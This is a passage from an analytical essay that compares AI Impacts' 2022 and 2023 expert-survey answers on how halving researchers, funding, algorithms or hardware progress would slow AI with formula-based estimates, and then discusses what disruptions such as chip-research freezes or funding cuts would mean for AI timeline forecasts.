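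At the long-run growth rate, a lasting loss of a third of AI papers would set the count back about six years. The data make a permanent collapse unlikely, but some parts of AI could easily have lost several years without it showing in the data.

### AI Impacts' questions about inputs

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected 738 responses from people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17 percent. Each person received a random selection of the questions. Some questions asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of one input, such as half as many researchers of the same quality.

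The table compares the median answers with estimates based on the formulas for effective compute and research output. The estimates assume that algorithms account for 40 percent of AI progress and better chips for 15 percent, which correspond to a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. These shares come from recent growth rates, so they fit the decade before 2022 only roughly.

| Change over the past decade | Progress lost, survey median | Progress lost, formulas |
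|---|---|---|
| Half as many researchers | 25% | 10–17% |
| Half as much funding | 35% | About 22% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% | No separate estimate |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 20% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% | 7% |

If AI advances at a steady pace, losing 25 percent of a decade's progress leaves it two and a half years behind, and losing 60 percent leaves it six years behind.

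The answers about researchers and funding imply elasticities of about 0.42 and 0.62, which are fairly close to the formulas. Funding pays for researchers as well as everything else, so about two thirds of its effect would come through people. That share is between the 80 percent weight on people that Douglas and Verstyuk use and the 41 percent implied by Anthropic's spending.

The hardware answer is more than eight times the estimate from the formulas. That estimate is probably too low, because the formulas assume that companies would have spent just as much on computers, and found the same algorithms, if computing had stayed expensive. AlexNet's success on cheap chips persuaded companies to invest in neural networks, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.

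But 60 percent looks too high. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is 54 percent as large as a 20-fold fall. Even if cheaper hardware had caused all of AI's progress, slowing the fall this much should have removed only 46 percent of that progress. The answer could be higher only if progress depended on passing a threshold, for example if neural networks were useless until computing reached a certain price. The medians also seem inconsistent, because if the losses from slower hardware and slower algorithms added up, the two changes together would have removed 110 percent of the progress.

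### The 2023 repeat

AI Impacts asked the questions again in October 2023 in a survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents again thought the falling cost of computing mattered most, and they thought researcher effort and progress in algorithms mattered least. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows these results in a chart but doesn't list the medians.

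The ranking of algorithms is puzzling because they tied for second place with training data in 2022. Opinions may have changed after ChatGPT, or the answers may be noisy. The October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, still ranks hardware first but no longer names the least important inputs.

More people than expected answered 0 percent or 100 percent to every question about inputs. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood. For example, a person who thought 80 percent of the progress would still have happened might have entered 80 instead of 20. There was also wide, real disagreement. AI Impacts has published the anonymous answers, so someone could check how much the medians change when the extreme answers are removed.

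Other parts of the survey show that wording can greatly change the answers. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't appear to have tested different wordings of the input questions.

The respondents may also know more about university research than about large AI companies. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents, and found that people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers at AI companies see more directly what happens when experiments have to wait for computers.

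The researchers are not expert forecasters, either. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. By July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its problems are much easier than famous open ones, but this fast progress suggests the forecast was too cautious. Judging what drove the past decade is easier than predicting the next three, but the forecast is still a reason to treat the medians as rough opinions.

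No newer results on inputs seem to be available. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote that AI Impacts had run another survey in 2024 and would publish the results soon, but AI Impacts listed none on its blog in January 2026. A different survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this doesn't show how much a funding cut would slow their work.

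### Halving a level and halving growth

In the survey questions about researchers and funding, the field has half of what it actually had in every year of the decade. The hardware question instead roughly halves a growth rate, so the gap between the hypothetical and actual levels widens each year.

Halving a company's computing power can set it back far less than halving the growth rate of that power. Suppose its computing power grows 2.5× a year. If the company has half as much as planned every year, it is a factor of two behind after ten years. If the growth rate halves instead, it is a factor of about 100 behind. Using the 35 percent answer about funding to estimate the effect of the compute slowdown would therefore greatly understate that effect.

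The public cut lowers the level of funding, so it should be compared with the answer about funding. If the cut removed 1 percent of the world's funding for AI research, probably an overestimate given what companies spend, an elasticity of 0.62 would put AI only about three weeks behind after ten years. The formulas gave an even shorter delay of 11 days for a milestone in 2037, partly because they include a long lag.

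The survey's hardware question is a closer match for the chip-research freeze. If the freeze took two years to affect products, chips would lose about 16 percent of their normal progress over ten years, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI responded as strongly as the survey median implies, it would end the decade about two years behind, rather than the seven months estimated earlier. Even if chips were the only cause of AI progress, the delay would be about 1.6 years. The seven-month estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out the spending and algorithms that cheaper chips make possible.

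No survey question exactly matches the compute slowdown, but the hardware question comes close. With a fixed budget, the scenario it describes would slow the growth of computing power by 46 percent, almost as much as the compute slowdown does. The 60 percent loss that respondents estimated is fairly close to the 50 percent that Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. The two methods roughly agree here that computing growth matters a great deal, although the survey answer is hard to take literally.

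### Forecasts that assume no disruption

The same surveys produced widely quoted forecasts of when AI will outperform humans at every task. The combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 one. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

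A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would surely count as a major disruption, so the 2047 date doesn't include the delay it would cause, and forecasters who want to account for that risk would have to add it. It is less clear whether a fall in AI investment would count, because most other science would continue. Some respondents probably allowed for ordinary booms and slumps in funding while others ignored them, so adding the full delay from a funding crisis to the 2047 date could count part of it twice.

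A second question in the survey left out the instruction about disruption. It asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later than for the first question. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as a possible explanation for the gap. But the second question also asked about occupations instead of tasks, and came after people had thought about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Because the questions differed in these other ways, the gap can't show how much delay researchers expect from disruption.
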